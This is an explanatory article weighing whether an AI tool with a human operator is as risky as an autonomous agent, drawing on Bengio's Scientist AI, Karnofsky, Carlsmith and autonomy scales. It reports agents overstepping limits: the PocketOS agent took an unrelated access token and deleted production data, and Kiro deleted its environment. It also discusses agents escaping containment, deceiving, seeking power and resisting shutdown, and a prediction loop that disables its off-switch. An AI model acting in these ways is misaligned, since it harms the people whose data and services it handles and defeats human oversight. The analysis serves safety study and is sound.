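# Is a powerful AI tool with a human operator as dangerous as an autonomous agent?

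## Tools, agents and what it means for two risks to be equal

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems differ in how much they do without human involvement. A chatbot that answers a medical question leaves the patient and the doctor to decide what happens next. A coding agent may edit a program, run it, find a fault and edit it again without its user stepping in. Much of the worry about advanced AI concerns agents, because a system acting on its own may pursue the wrong goal, or use harmful means to reach the right one. Some researchers therefore favor building powerful systems that only answer, predict or propose, and leave every decision to a human operator.

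Others doubt that this removes the danger. A machine's disastrous plan does as much damage when a person carries it out as when the machine acts alone, and a person who approves every plan without reading it only adds delay. But a person may also read the plan and refuse. Weighing these possibilities requires knowing which systems are being compared and what "as dangerous" means.

### One repair, four arrangements

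Suppose a company's web server has slowed down because its memory is nearly full. The usual remedy is a restart, which interrupts the service for up to a minute. Microsoft uses almost exactly this example in its documentation for Azure SRE (site reliability engineering) Agent, an AI system for such work. In the read-only mode described in an earlier Microsoft guide, the system inspects the server, reports on it and advises the engineer, who decides whether to run the restart command. In Review mode, the system proposes the restart and waits for an administrator to click Approve or Deny. In Autonomous mode, it restarts the server and reports afterwards.

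A middle course is for the agent to work without approvals while a person watches and can stop it. Many users of Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, gradually move towards this. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people who have used it for fewer than 50 sessions choose full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure exceeds 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers, so at least some of them are still watching.

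A non-agentic system, or tool, returns answers, predictions or plans, but has no goals of its own and takes no action in the world. An autonomous agent chooses and carries out actions towards a goal without a person deciding each step, whether or not someone is watching. An approval-gated agent proposes each action and waits for a person to allow it. The operator is the person who directs the system, judges its output and decides what to do. Microsoft's read-only mode only approximates a tool, because it queries live systems. In some cases it also has "contributor" access, which normally includes the power to make changes, just to read configuration data.

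Others use "agent" and "tool" more loosely than this report does. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found that "AI agent" still has no standard definition. OpenAI emphasizes that the system accomplishes tasks independently, while Anthropic emphasizes that the model directs its own process. Developers also use "tool" to mean a function that an agent can call, such as a web browser or a payment service. A system with many tools of that kind is an agent in this report's sense, not a tool.

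### What makes a system an agent

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) breaks agency into three components. Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it. Affordances are the actions a system can take in the world; a person with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but paralysed, may be highly intelligent but have no affordances. Goal-directedness means preferring some outcomes to others, all else being equal, and choosing outputs to bring them about. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. An image classifier trained only to give accurate probabilities has no such preference, but it would acquire one if its developers made one category count double. A language model trained only to predict human text also has no goal, though the later training that makes it follow instructions typically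 gives it one.

Each component comes in degrees, and affordances are the easiest to misjudge. Microsoft notes that its agent can run any command a user could run through the same command-line interface, if the agent's permissions allow it. Sometimes an agent finds more affordances than anyone meant to give it. In April 2026, a coding agent at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, encountered a credential mismatch during a routine task in a test environment. Aquino (2026) recounts in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* that the agent searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file, and used it to delete a storage volume. The company lost its production database and its backups.

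Bengio and colleagues claim that an AI system needs all three components to threaten a loss of human control, so that removing one would deal with most such risks. They aim to eliminate goal-directedness and keep affordances small in their proposed system, Scientist AI. Their claim covers only loss of control, and they concede that somebody could use a system without goals to design a biological weapon.

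Other researchers break agency down differently. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) assess it by how directly a system affects the world, how far ahead its goals reach and how little a person specifies its behaviour. They rate systems that mainly predict, such as image classifiers, as low in agency. In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues add adaptability and the complexity of the environment, and see no clear line between agents and other systems. A pure tool is therefore an idealisation. Scaffolding, the ordinary code around a model, can make a system more agentic without changing the model itself, by calling it repeatedly, feeding it observations and carrying out its outputs.

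How much a person takes part is a separate matter. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, distinguish agency, the capacity to form and carry out an intention, from autonomy, the extent to which a system's design lets it run without its user. An agent that can only call a calculator, but does so all day unsupervised, has little agency and much autonomy. An agent with many powers that keeps stopping for feedback is the reverse. Their scale describes autonomy by the role left to the user:

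| Level | User's role | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans the work, takes the decisions and calls on the system for help |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and preferences; can pause the agent but may have no way to take over |
| 4 | Approver | Steps in only to clear obstacles, supply credentials or sign off consequential actions |
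| 5 | Observer | Reads the activity logs and holds an emergency off-switch |

The engineer who receives advice about the server is at level 1, and the administrator with the Approve button is at about level 4. (The scale uses "operator" only for level 1, but under the wider definition above, an approver is also an operator.) The AI Agent Index (2025), a survey of 30 prominent agents, puts chat agents at levels 1 to 3 and browser agents at levels 4 to 5. It puts business agents at levels 1 to 2 while people are designing them and at levels 3 to 5 once they are in use.

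Developers can therefore put a human in charge in two ways. They can leave out part of what would make the system an agent, as with a tool, or they can build a complete agent and add a step where a human approves its actions. Arguments about "keeping a human in the loop" often fail to distinguish the two. Feng and colleagues argue that if an approval-level agent can do something dangerous after one simple click, its risk is similar to that of a fully autonomous agent. Whether the risks are similar depends on what one measures.

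### Three senses of "equally risky"

Engineers who assess nuclear plants faced this problem long ago. In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) define risk as the answer to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and how bad the consequences would be. The answer is a list of scenarios, each with its probability and damage. They reject the common formula "probability times consequence" because it treats a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance as equal whenever their products are equal.

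If we list the scenarios in which each of two systems could cause harm, with the damage and probability of each scenario, the systems can be risk-equivalent in several senses. They may have the same worst possible harm, which is the largest damage on each list. They may have the same expected harm, which is the sum of every damage multiplied by its probability. Or they may have the same ways of failing, which means the same scenarios appear on both lists, whatever their probabilities.

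The failing server shows that two systems can match on one measure of risk and differ on another. Suppose that losing the production database would cost $1 million, and that an autonomous agent with full permissions deletes it by mistake once in 10,000 repairs. The expected harm is $100 per repair. If a tool recommends the same deletion equally often, but the engineer using it catches nine in ten of these mistakes, the expected harm is $10. The worst possible harm is still $1 million, since the engineer can delete the database too. If the agent instead can't delete anything but restarts the wrong server once in ten repairs, at a cost of $1,000, its expected harm is again $100, but the most harm it can do in one repair falls from $1 million to $1,000. Agents and tools also fail in different ways. An agent can search for a forgotten access token, as the one at PocketOS did, which a tool can't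 do, while a tired engineer can paste a tool's advice into the wrong window.

Kaplan and Garrick also separate a hazard, the source of danger, from the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. The ocean is the same hazard to a rowboat and to the *Queen Elizabeth*, but the risk is greater in the rowboat. A human operator is a safeguard whose vigilance makes bad scenarios less likely but still possible. Removing goal-directedness from a system, if developers can do it, makes some of those scenarios impossible. Someone who says that a tool with an operator is "just as dangerous" as an agent may be talking about the hazard, while someone who disagrees is talking about the risk, and both can be right.

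Which sense of equal risk we should use depends on the stakes. A company that repairs thousands of servers can reasonably compare risks by expected harm, because its losses average out. Human extinction can't be averaged out this way, so Bengio and colleagues insist on treating likelihood and severity separately.

### A first-order account of expected harm

Expected harm is nevertheless the sense in which an operator could make the most visible difference, so it helps to have its parts laid out. The sum below is this reference's own device, a piece of bookkeeping and not a result from the risk literature:

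Expected harm = N × p × (1 − c) × L + O + G

N is the number of actions the system proposes over some period, and p is the share of them that are dangerous by mistake. The catch rate, c, is the share of dangerous proposals that the operator or an automated check stops. L is the average loss when a dangerous action goes through. O is the harm from misuse, which is harm the operator intends. G is the harm from misalignment, which means the system has goals that go against the wishes of its developers and users. G includes only harm that gets past the checks.

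Suppose an AI system proposes 10,000 actions a year, one in a thousand is dangerous, and each dangerous action that is carried out causes $20,000 in losses. If nobody checks the proposals, the first part of the sum is $200,000 a year. An operator who catches 90% of the dangerous ones reduces it to $20,000. But an agent that doesn't have to wait for approval will probably do more work, and at 50,000 actions a year the figure would be $1 million. The agent's expected loss is then ten times that of the tool with an operator per action and fifty times per year, but the additional factor of five arises only because the agent does more work.

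The remaining terms also depend on the arrangement. A tool's N can rise only as fast as its operator can read, whereas an agent may take several consequential actions in quick succession before a human notices, as Chan and colleagues point out. Backups and narrow permissions lower L, and an off-switch does too if someone reaches it while the damage is still under way. Only 0.8% of the almost one million agent actions in Anthropic's sample appeared irreversible, as classified by the company's own model, Claude, but a rare action can still account for most of the loss.

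O is not multiplied by (1 − c), because an operator who wants the harm will not stop it. O depends on how much the system adds to the operator's own abilities, and an agent may add more than a tool because its performance depends less on its user's skill. G is zero by definition for a pure tool, but not for an approval-gated agent. A catch rate measured on accidental mistakes would be a poor guide to G, because a system with aims of its own could favour proposals that a bored approver would let through.

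A catch rate also has to count the actions that no human reviews. Microsoft's Review mode shows its buttons only for operations on the company's cloud infrastructure, and emails go out without them. Settings can also remove an approval step. In December 2025, part of Amazon's cloud business lost a cost-management service for 13 hours after engineers let an AI coding agent, Kiro, make changes, according to a *Financial Times* story that Reuters relayed. The agent had reportedly chosen to delete and recreate its environment. Amazon blamed a misconfigured role, not AI. Its spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorization by default, but that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected. On either account, the check people assumed was there did not stop the action.

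The sum's worst simplification is treating its terms as independent. Anthropic found some form of human involvement in 87% of agent actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. One likely reason, it says, is that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, so a higher N can lower c. A low p can also lower c, because Microsoft advises customers to move whatever they consistently approve to Autonomous mode, where the human catch rate is zero.

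The link between c and L can mislead even more. Suppose there are ten dangerous proposals. Nine are obvious and would each cause a loss of $1,000, while the tenth is subtle and would cause a loss of $1 million. An operator who stops only the nine obvious ones has a catch rate of 90%. Because the average loss across all ten is $100,900, the formula predicts a total loss of $100,900, but the actual loss is $1 million. It is safer to calculate L from the proposals that people miss.

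The sum leaves out some harms. Alongside failure and abuse, Shavit and colleagues list vulnerability, in which the system is co-opted by an outside attacker whose aims are neither the operator's nor the machine's. Chan and colleagues describe a hiring agent whose bias shows only across years of decisions, none of which an approver would have had reason to refuse. Wrongly refusing an action can also cause harm, as when an engineer denies a restart and leaves customers with a broken service. Kaplan and Garrick would put scenarios nobody has thought of in a separate category, "other", and assign it a probability. They add that such ignorance cannot by itself favour one option, because it affects every option.

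It is hard to put real numbers into the sum, and the best records of people supervising machines come from systems that act, such as trading programs that send orders, autopilots that move control surfaces, and coding assistants that edit files and run commands. None of these is a tool in the strict sense. Their histories are evidence about the human half of the pair, namely how often people catch errors, how fast they can take over, and how long stretches of good performance affect their attention. They are not evidence about the G of a non-agentic system. These systems can also keep acting when the person does nothing. An autopilot keeps flying when the pilot stops paying attention, whereas a tool's advice has no effect until somebody acts on it. A coding assistant that needs approval before it acts is closer to a tool in this respect, but the danger is that people may approve its actions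 too easily.

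## The case that a human operator makes the combination safer

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticized the Singularity Institute, a group working on the dangers of advanced AI, for neglecting the difference between a tool and an agent. His argument, which a forum member reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, uses Google Maps as an example. The program scores possible routes by factors such as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings, ask for another or ignore it. Google Maps plans routes far better than most drivers, but it has no goal that tricking them would serve.

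Karnofsky argued that a tool and an agent differ by a single instruction. Both start by calculating which action would maximize some quantity, such as the speed of a journey, given the data they have. The agent's next instruction is to carry out that action, while the tool's is to explain to its user which action came out best, what would probably happen along the way, and which other actions scored well. If programmers can separate the calculating from the acting, they can swap that instruction without making the system less intelligent. A tool may still misinterpret a question and rank a bad option first, but Karnofsky saw no reason to expect it to deceive anyone about its results.

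Karnofsky had already heard several objections. Some people thought that advanced AI would have to rewrite its own code and would become an agent in the process. Karnofsky answered that the rewriting could stop after a set number of rounds and produce a new tool. Others thought a tool would need to gather data, which is a kind of action. But a tool can work with a fixed set of data and recommend that people collect more. Others expected teams racing for power to build agents anyway. Karnofsky replied that the remedy would then be security to stop people launching unsafe agents, because reckless teams were unlikely to use research on giving agents good goals.

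The argument works for Google Maps because programmers wrote the calculating and the acting as separate steps. Today's most capable models are neural networks, which acquire their behavior in training instead of having each step written by a programmer. A network that proposes a chess move instantly has learned to plan without any explicit search in its code. Deleting the instruction to act therefore doesn't show that the remaining calculation is free of goals. A model with its own goals could pursue them through the wording of its reports, so a safe tool has to lack goals as well as the ability to act. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known researcher, had argued that even a machine that only answers questions needs goals to decide how to think.

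### Why goals are the part to remove

In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues try to secure this by removing goals, one of the three components of agency. Removing intelligence would remove most of the benefit, because intelligence is what makes a system useful. Affordances are hard to remove completely, because even a system on a sealed computer can affect the world through the people who talk to it.

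Their argument starts from the observation that some things are useful for almost any goal. A system that pursues a goal is more likely to reach it if nobody switches the system off, and if it has more resources and more control over its surroundings. Hiding its aims also helps while it is weaker than the people around it. So a harmless-sounding goal can lead to self-preservation, power-seeking and deception that nobody asked for. Current training gives models goals in two ways. Models learn to imitate human text, which is full of people pursuing their own ends, and reinforcement learning then rewards the models for the results of their actions. *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (Bengio, September 2026) describes recent incidents in which agents escaped their containment to cheat on tasks, tried to evade detection and coordinated towards goals that nobody had specified.

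The chain starts with goals. A system that doesn't prefer one future to another has no use for survival or power, however intelligent it is, so G falls towards zero in the sum for expected harm. This argument is conceptual. The limits on affordances are a second line of defense in case some goal-directedness remains.

### Scientist AI

The system they propose, Scientist AI, has two parts. A world model generates theories of cause and effect that might explain the data, and weights each theory by how well it fits and how short it is. Every additional bit needed to write a theory down halves its starting weight. An inference machine then takes a question and a possible answer, and returns the probability that the answer is true, averaged over the theories. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the input is the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, and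 the output is 0.05. (LawZero is the organization that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched in Montreal in June 2025 to build the system, with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*.)

The averaging matters for safety. Suppose two theories explain the evidence on a new drug equally well, but one predicts no liver damage and the other predicts a 40% chance of it. Scientist AI should answer 20%. A model trained in the ordinary way can end up with either theory, and half the time it would end up with the one that predicts no liver damage.

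Several features are meant to keep the inference machine from having goals. It has no memory between queries, so it can't carry a goal from one to the next. Each consistent question has exactly one correct probability, which leaves no room to choose an answer for its effects. The preference for short theories also penalizes any theory with a hidden agenda, since ten extra bits of instructions would cut its weight by a factor of 1,024. It is less clear whether this can work at scale. When the 2025 paper appeared, researchers had tried the underlying methods only on specialized theories, with networks much smaller than those of leading AI systems.

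### From honest training to a safety theorem

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical argument about the part of the design that assigns the probabilities, which it calls the Predictor. The paper derives a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor.

The first step is to sort the training data to keep the Predictor from imitating people, including their lies and ambitions. Direct measurements, the results of executed programs and proven statements count as facts. Nearly everything else is recorded as a claim, with its source and date. For example, the Predictor would learn that the Flat Earth Society claimed in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward, and would assess separately whether that is true.

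Training then pushes the Predictor's answers towards the probabilities that follow from this data and a broad prior by Bayes' rule. The loss measures how far the answers are from those probabilities, and is zero only when every answer matches. Honesty here means giving that probability regardless of the answer's effects, so an honest answer can still be wrong if there is little data.

Another restriction, called consequence-invariance, limits what training may reward. Chatbot developers commonly reward answers that human raters like, and so reward an answer's effect on its reader. The Predictor's developers may not reward, penalize or select any version of it because of what its answers bring about, or would bring about. This also rules out choosing between saved versions by checking which one forecast best after release. The developers may use later observations of what the answers led to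 only as data for a new training run. The Predictor still learns to forecast consequences, including those of its own answers, but it never scores better for causing them.

Suppose a marker moves left or right along a number line, one step at a time, and a forecast of "right" makes a step to the right more likely. A predictor could steer the marker to +10 by forecasting "right" whenever the marker is below 10 and "left" whenever it is above. If the two directions are otherwise symmetrical, a consequence-invariant predictor can't do this, because any pull towards +10 comes with an equal pull towards −10. It could still steer the marker to zero, which is its own mirror image, so how much protection consequence invariance gives depends on the symmetries in the situation.

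Real training is imperfect, so the Predictor will make lopsided errors. The rest of the argument is about how likely those errors are to be dangerous. It assumes a guardrail, which is ordinary code that uses the Predictor to estimate how much releasing an answer, compared with staying silent, would raise the odds of a harm the designers have named. If the increase reaches a threshold, the code returns "noprediction" instead of the answer. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, and a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the user gets "noprediction".

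A Predictor counts as dangerous if it raises the odds of the harm above a set limit even behind this guardrail. The argument concerns harms that a single wrong answer can't cause, such as a system's escape from human oversight. To cause one, the Predictor would have to underestimate the danger again and again, in answers that fit together. In the paper's example, a Predictor guards a mental-health chatbot that gradually makes 100 healthy users severely ill. Suppose this takes 100 wrongly approved replies per user, and one Predictor in a hundred makes any given mistake. If the mistakes were independent, the share of Predictors making all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000.

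The theorem groups Predictors by their loss. Let R be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training begins, and let C be the largest factor by which training raises that share within a group. Then, at every stage of training:

Probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

The bound holds because the dangerous share within each group is at most C times what it was at the start, and so at most C × R. The average over all the groups can't exceed that. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

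### What the theorem assumes and leaves out

The argument depends on R and C, and the authors concede that nobody can compute either in practice. They expect R to be small because dangerous errors have to form a very specific pattern, and C to be small because training gets no signal towards that pattern. Testers could refute these expectations by finding many dangerous Predictors with similar losses, but finding none would not confirm them. R is especially hard to estimate for the Predictors that matter most, those that predict well, because a network with random settings almost never does.

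The argument is weakest at the figure of 10^−20,000. The paper says that the theorem doesn't assume independent mistakes, and in a trained network they would hardly be independent. A Predictor that had failed to learn about one form of manipulation could miss it in all 10,000 replies. A small goal-directed process hidden in the network could also produce thousands of matching errors. The paper's response is that this pattern should be rare whatever produces it. But it accepts that the pattern could stop being rare if dangerous errors happen to be ones that barely affect the loss, and that it only partly solves the problem of beliefs a network holds but can't put into words.

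Another assumption is that perfectly honest answers would be safe behind the guardrail. But the guardrail checks answers one at a time, and small risks can add up. If each of 1,000 answers raised the log-odds of a disaster (the natural logarithm of its odds) by only 0.01, and the increases added together, the odds would rise about 22,000-fold.

Even if every assumption holds, the theorem limits only G, the harm from misalignment. It doesn't cover people who use an honest Predictor to do harm, though the guardrail may stop some of them, or mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. It also doesn't cover an agent with the Predictor inside, which somebody could build by repeatedly asking what an agent would do next and carrying out the answers. It leaves out interactions between several Predictors, and data that someone has chosen to steer the result.

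The proof does not involve a human operator. The guardrail determines whether an answer is released, and the theorem would be the same if another program received the answer. The theorem supports the claim that a tool can be free of dangerous goals, which is half of the case that the combination is safer, and any protection from the operator's judgment is additional.

LawZero's evidence so far is mostly theoretical. The 2026 paper leaves empirical validation to future work and lists what the data-sorting software must achieve without giving an algorithm for it. An experimental paper on LawZero's research page tests ordinary language models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families. Researchers masked part of a model's internal activity at one sentence, or added noise to it, and the models could identify the sentence, often with perfect accuracy. The researchers discuss whether such a signal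 could let a model detect that it is in training. That would be a reason to worry about models with goals, but the experiments don't test whether Scientist AI would lack goals.

LawZero's first product may also fall outside the theorem. According to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, LawZero's immediate aim is a guardrail that attaches to existing models. The 2025 plan was to make such a guardrail by fine-tuning an existing model, but the theorem's Predictor does not start from a pre-trained language model, because such models have learned to imitate people.

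### Answers that change what they predict

A tool that takes no action still affects the world through the people who read its output. Suppose it forecasts a 90% chance that a bank will fail. Depositors read the forecast and withdraw their money, and the bank probably fails. If the forecast had been 5%, they would have left their money alone, and the bank would probably have survived. Either forecast is accurate once people have read it, so a system optimized only for accuracy could give either one. LawZero gives the example of a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose a World Cup match and then loses it on purpose.

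Karnofsky's proposal already had this problem. One commenter asked whether the tool should predict what happens if people carry out a plan, or what happens if the computer displays it. The two predictions can differ, because people may react to a plan without following it.

Bengio and colleagues first suggested asking the system what would happen if nobody saw its answer, for example because the computer deleted it at once. The bank forecast would then describe depositors who had not read it, so the system would have no self-fulfilling answers to choose from. But the forecast could be wrong in the real world, where depositors do read it. And if the hypothetical contradicts the training data, the probability is undefined because it is conditional on something impossible, so any answer will fit. Bengio and colleagues therefore added a second copy of the system to judge whether releasing the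 answer would do harm.

In the 2026 paper, the Predictor treats the release of a forecast as an event that has effects. The surrounding code searches for a number that the Predictor would still give if that number were released. The bank example has two such numbers, 5% and 90%. The code chooses between them by written rules that people can audit, such as taking the one with the lower predicted harm. If no such number exists, the code can take the closest one. Training never rewards the Predictor for favoring either outcome.

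If the training works as intended, this is a good answer to the charge that the Predictor itself would steer events. The forecasts would still influence events, though. Whoever writes the rule that selects the 5% forecast over the 90% one helps decide whether the bank survives, and that rule relies on the Predictor's own estimates of harm.

### What the person adds

Most systems on the market do have goals, and for them the case has to rest on human control. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue that the more control a user gives a system, the greater the risk to people. They rank systems on five levels. At the first, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the model chooses between paths that programmers have written. At the third, it picks which functions to call and with what inputs, and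 at the fourth, it decides whether the program continues. At the fifth, it writes and runs new code. Below that level, developers still decide which code the system can use, so they can, for example, block it from contacting outsiders, but a system that writes its own code may find a way around the block.

The paper then considers how greater autonomy affects 14 values. It concludes that risk rises for nine of them, including safety, security, privacy and accuracy, and that autonomy can help or harm the other five, including efficiency. It finds no clear benefit in full autonomy and many foreseeable harms, and it favors semi-autonomous systems that people can override. Others reply that highly capable AI could compensate for human error and irrationality.

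The ranking is based on research papers, product descriptions and news reports rather than accident rates. It also takes little account of human approval. A coding agent that writes and runs new programs seems to belong on the top step whether or not a person must approve its actions first. The ranking mainly supports limiting what a system can do, which lowers the worst possible harm even when the operator is careless.

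Mitchell and colleagues cite a false alarm in 1980 as evidence that people themselves make a system safer. Computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America, and bomber crews and command posts prepared for war. Then people compared the different warning systems and realized that there was no attack. The computers were close to a tool in the strict sense, since they displayed a warning and left the response to people. An automatic response could have started a nuclear war. People could catch the error without being cleverer than the machine because they had a second source of information, which someone reading an AI's long argument may not have. We also can't estimate from one near miss how often people would catch such errors, especially since a bad enough failure would leave no survivors to report it.

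Even an operator who fails to notice anything wrong limits the harm, because people need time to read and act, have to sleep, and can't be in two places at once. An AI agent, by contrast, can run as many copies of itself as it has computers for. A plan too large for one operator requires other people, each of whom may refuse or go to the police. Few operators would knowingly carry out a plan to destroy the world, since they live in it too.

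People also have long practice in stopping other people. An employer can take away a password, a court can send someone to prison, and even a dictator eventually dies. A tool stops being used once its operator is gone, whereas an agent that seeks to preserve itself may resist being switched off, or copy itself somewhere else first. Bengio and colleagues point out that agreements between people tend to hold when neither side can be sure of winning a conflict. That check usually still applies to an operator with a tool, but they note that it might not apply to an agent far more capable than humans.

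How much this protects us depends on the tool. Someone trying to take over a country needs the cooperation of thousands of people, who have time to resist, but someone releasing a pathogen designed with the tool's help needs only one opportunity.

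## The case that the operator supplies the agency the tool lacks

An operator is a safeguard only against harm that the operator doesn't want. Suppose someone wants to take over a country and has a tool that can answer any question about how to do it. Although the tool has no goals of its own, it and its user together may be able to do whatever an autonomous agent with the same goal could do. If so, developers would gain little by leaving agency out of the tool, because the operator would supply it.

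### The argument in steps

This argument replies to an account of how AI agents could cause a catastrophe. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) considers systems that combine three properties. Advanced capability means outperforming the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking, persuasion or military strategy. Agentic planning means making and carrying out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. Strategic awareness means that this model represents fairly accurately what would follow from gaining or losing power over people. A strategically aware system could work out what would happen if it had more computers or tried to stop people from switching it off.

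Carlsmith expects such systems to have reasons to seek power, which would make the harm unusually hard to contain. Unlike nuclear contamination, a power-seeking agent would try to defeat the people containing it. In 2021 Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe of this kind (one that destroys humanity's long-term potential) by 2070 at about 5%, and a year later raised the estimate to above 10%.

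A program that writes a business plan on request doesn't count as an agentic planner, unless it writes the plan to advance some objective of its own. A tool can therefore have advanced capability without the other two properties. *Catastrophe without Agency*, an essay that a user called ZenoSr posted on 20 October 2025 and one of the entries in EA Forum's *‘Essays on Longtermism’ Competition* (2025), replies that a person can supply them. The argument runs roughly as follows:

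1. An actor that combines advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness can cause an existential catastrophe.
2. It makes no difference whether all three belong to one machine or a machine has some and a person has the rest.
3. A tool can have advanced capability, and its operator already has the other two.
4. So an operator with such a tool can cause an existential catastrophe.

ZenoSr mainly argues that the danger from people with tools could come sooner, and doesn't claim to know which of the two risks is greater. These premises don't show that a person with a tool is as dangerous as an agent. Carlsmith deliberately set the capability threshold low enough to include systems that might not be very threatening, so an actor can meet all three conditions without posing much risk. Carlsmith's estimate of more than 10% also depends on later premises, including that developers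 will find it hard to build such systems without objectives that lead to unintended power-seeking. A comparable estimate for people with tools would depend on how many people with access would want a catastrophe, or accept one to gain power, and how many of them would succeed. That estimate could be higher or lower than Carlsmith's, but it needs its own evidence.

### Paperclips and centrifuges

ZenoSr illustrates the argument by changing a thought experiment from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In the original, an AI system with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible works out that it can make more by turning all available matter, including people, into paperclips. In ZenoSr's version, the system is a "planning zombie", which is superb at organizing production but can't plan strategically. A person who wants power writes step-by-step plans that exploit its abilities, makes any decision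 that needs strategic judgment, hides the operation and expands it, leaving everyone else dead or permanently powerless.

The new version ends much like Bostrom's, but it replaces a machine that maximizes paperclips and has no use for people with a person who wants power. Most people who want power also want subjects, customers or admirers, which is a reason to leave others alive. ZenoSr answers that a permanent loss of control over the future would be an existential catastrophe even if most of humanity survived it. That is fair, but the essay doesn't explain what would keep everyone powerless after the ruler died. An heir could inherit the tool, though each succession would give opponents another chance to regain control.

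If the operator has to supply the strategy at every critical point, the strategy of the operator and tool together can't be much better than the operator's own.

ZenoSr's real-world comparison is Stuxnet, malware that the United States developed to sabotage centrifuges in Iran's nuclear program. Stuxnet had no aims of its own, and people spent years gathering intelligence and planning and coordinating the attack. The case shows that software without goals can do serious damage when people direct it. It is weaker evidence that a person with a tool can match an agent, because the human work was slow and required a state's resources. Stuxnet also ran without anyone approving its steps once it was inside the plant, so it wasn't a tool in the strict sense.

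The essay's claim about timing has held up less well. ZenoSr thought extraordinary capability might arrive well before software that can plan for itself. Coding agents that plan and carry out long tasks are now in everyday use, so the period in which people have very powerful tools but no comparable agents may be short.

### A loop that turns a predictor into an agent

In ZenoSr's story, the person does the strategic planning. A more mechanical version of the argument leaves that to the tool too, and needs only a few lines of ordinary code:

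```
goal = X
history = empty
repeat:
    action  = predict(what an agent with this goal would do next, given history)
    result  = execute(action)
    history = history + action + result
```

A program can turn a predictor into an agent by querying it for what an agent with goal X would do next, doing that, recording the result and repeating. Bengio and colleagues concede that a user could do this, on purpose or by accident, with Scientist AI, the goal-free predictor they propose. One of their examples is a user who asks how to build a dangerous new weapon and reports what happened after each step. Scientist AI returns probabilities, not actions, so the program would have to give it a list of possible actions and carry out the one it gives the highest probability. A language model trained only to predict text would also work. If the prompt describes a person with certain goals, the model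 continues with what such a person would probably have written.

The code supplies everything the predictor lacks. Its first line sets a goal, and the `execute` line provides affordances, or ways to act on the world. The history, which can be a plain text file, stores the memory between queries that Scientist AI is designed not to have.

The wording of a question can introduce behavior the user never wanted. A predictor asked what an *agent* would do has to predict the agent's bad behavior too. If an agent pursuing X would disable its own off-switch, the accurate answer includes disabling the off-switch, even though the predictor has no preference about being switched off. The loop can therefore seek power without any part of it wanting power. In the sum for expected harm, G is zero for the predictor alone but may not be zero for the loop.

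Carlsmith describes how separate programs could together automate the work of a chief executive. One could generate plans, another could predict their effect on long-term earnings, a third could predict whether a panel of human judges would find them legal and ethical, and a fourth could divide the chosen plan into tasks. The combined system plans and acts to raise earnings, even though none of the four programs has that goal.

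In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky found it reassuring that programmers can easily change the last step. For example, IBM's Watson, which played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could have displayed its best answers with their scores instead of speaking them. But a programmer who can replace "execute" with "display" can usually change it back. In *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”*, a reader of the same forum asked what the machine-level difference is between a tool ordered to reach a goal and an agent programmed with that goal. In this loop, the difference can be as small as the `execute` line.

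### A person at the execute step

Suppose `execute` now displays the action on a screen, and a person carries it out and types in the result. The goal, the predictor and the question stay the same, so the predictor's first piece of advice is also the same.

The most visible difference between having a person and having code carry out a plan is the pace. If a plan has 1,000 steps and code takes two seconds per step, it finishes in about 33 minutes. A person who takes two minutes per step needs about 33 hours, which is most of a working week. This gives other people longer to notice, and the plan stops whenever the person stops working on it.

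The person can also refuse a step. Suppose that 20 of the 1,000 steps reveal a harmful purpose, and that an operator who would object has a one-in-ten chance of recognizing each. If those chances were independent, the operator would have about an 88% chance of recognizing at least one. The true figure would probably be lower, since someone who accepts the first suspicious step may find the next one easier to accept.

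A human operator can also add to what an AI tool is able to do. Software is limited to its permissions and the machines it can reach, but an operator can sign a lease, walk into a laboratory or reassure a suspicious bank clerk.

Carlsmith thinks that letting people do some of the tasks in such a system may be a useful check, but that it may make no difference if their work doesn't meaningfully constrain what the system does. An operator who shares the goal or never reads the steps doesn't meaningfully constrain it, though the plan still depends on that person's time, health and freedom.

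### Whether the pair has the agent's risk

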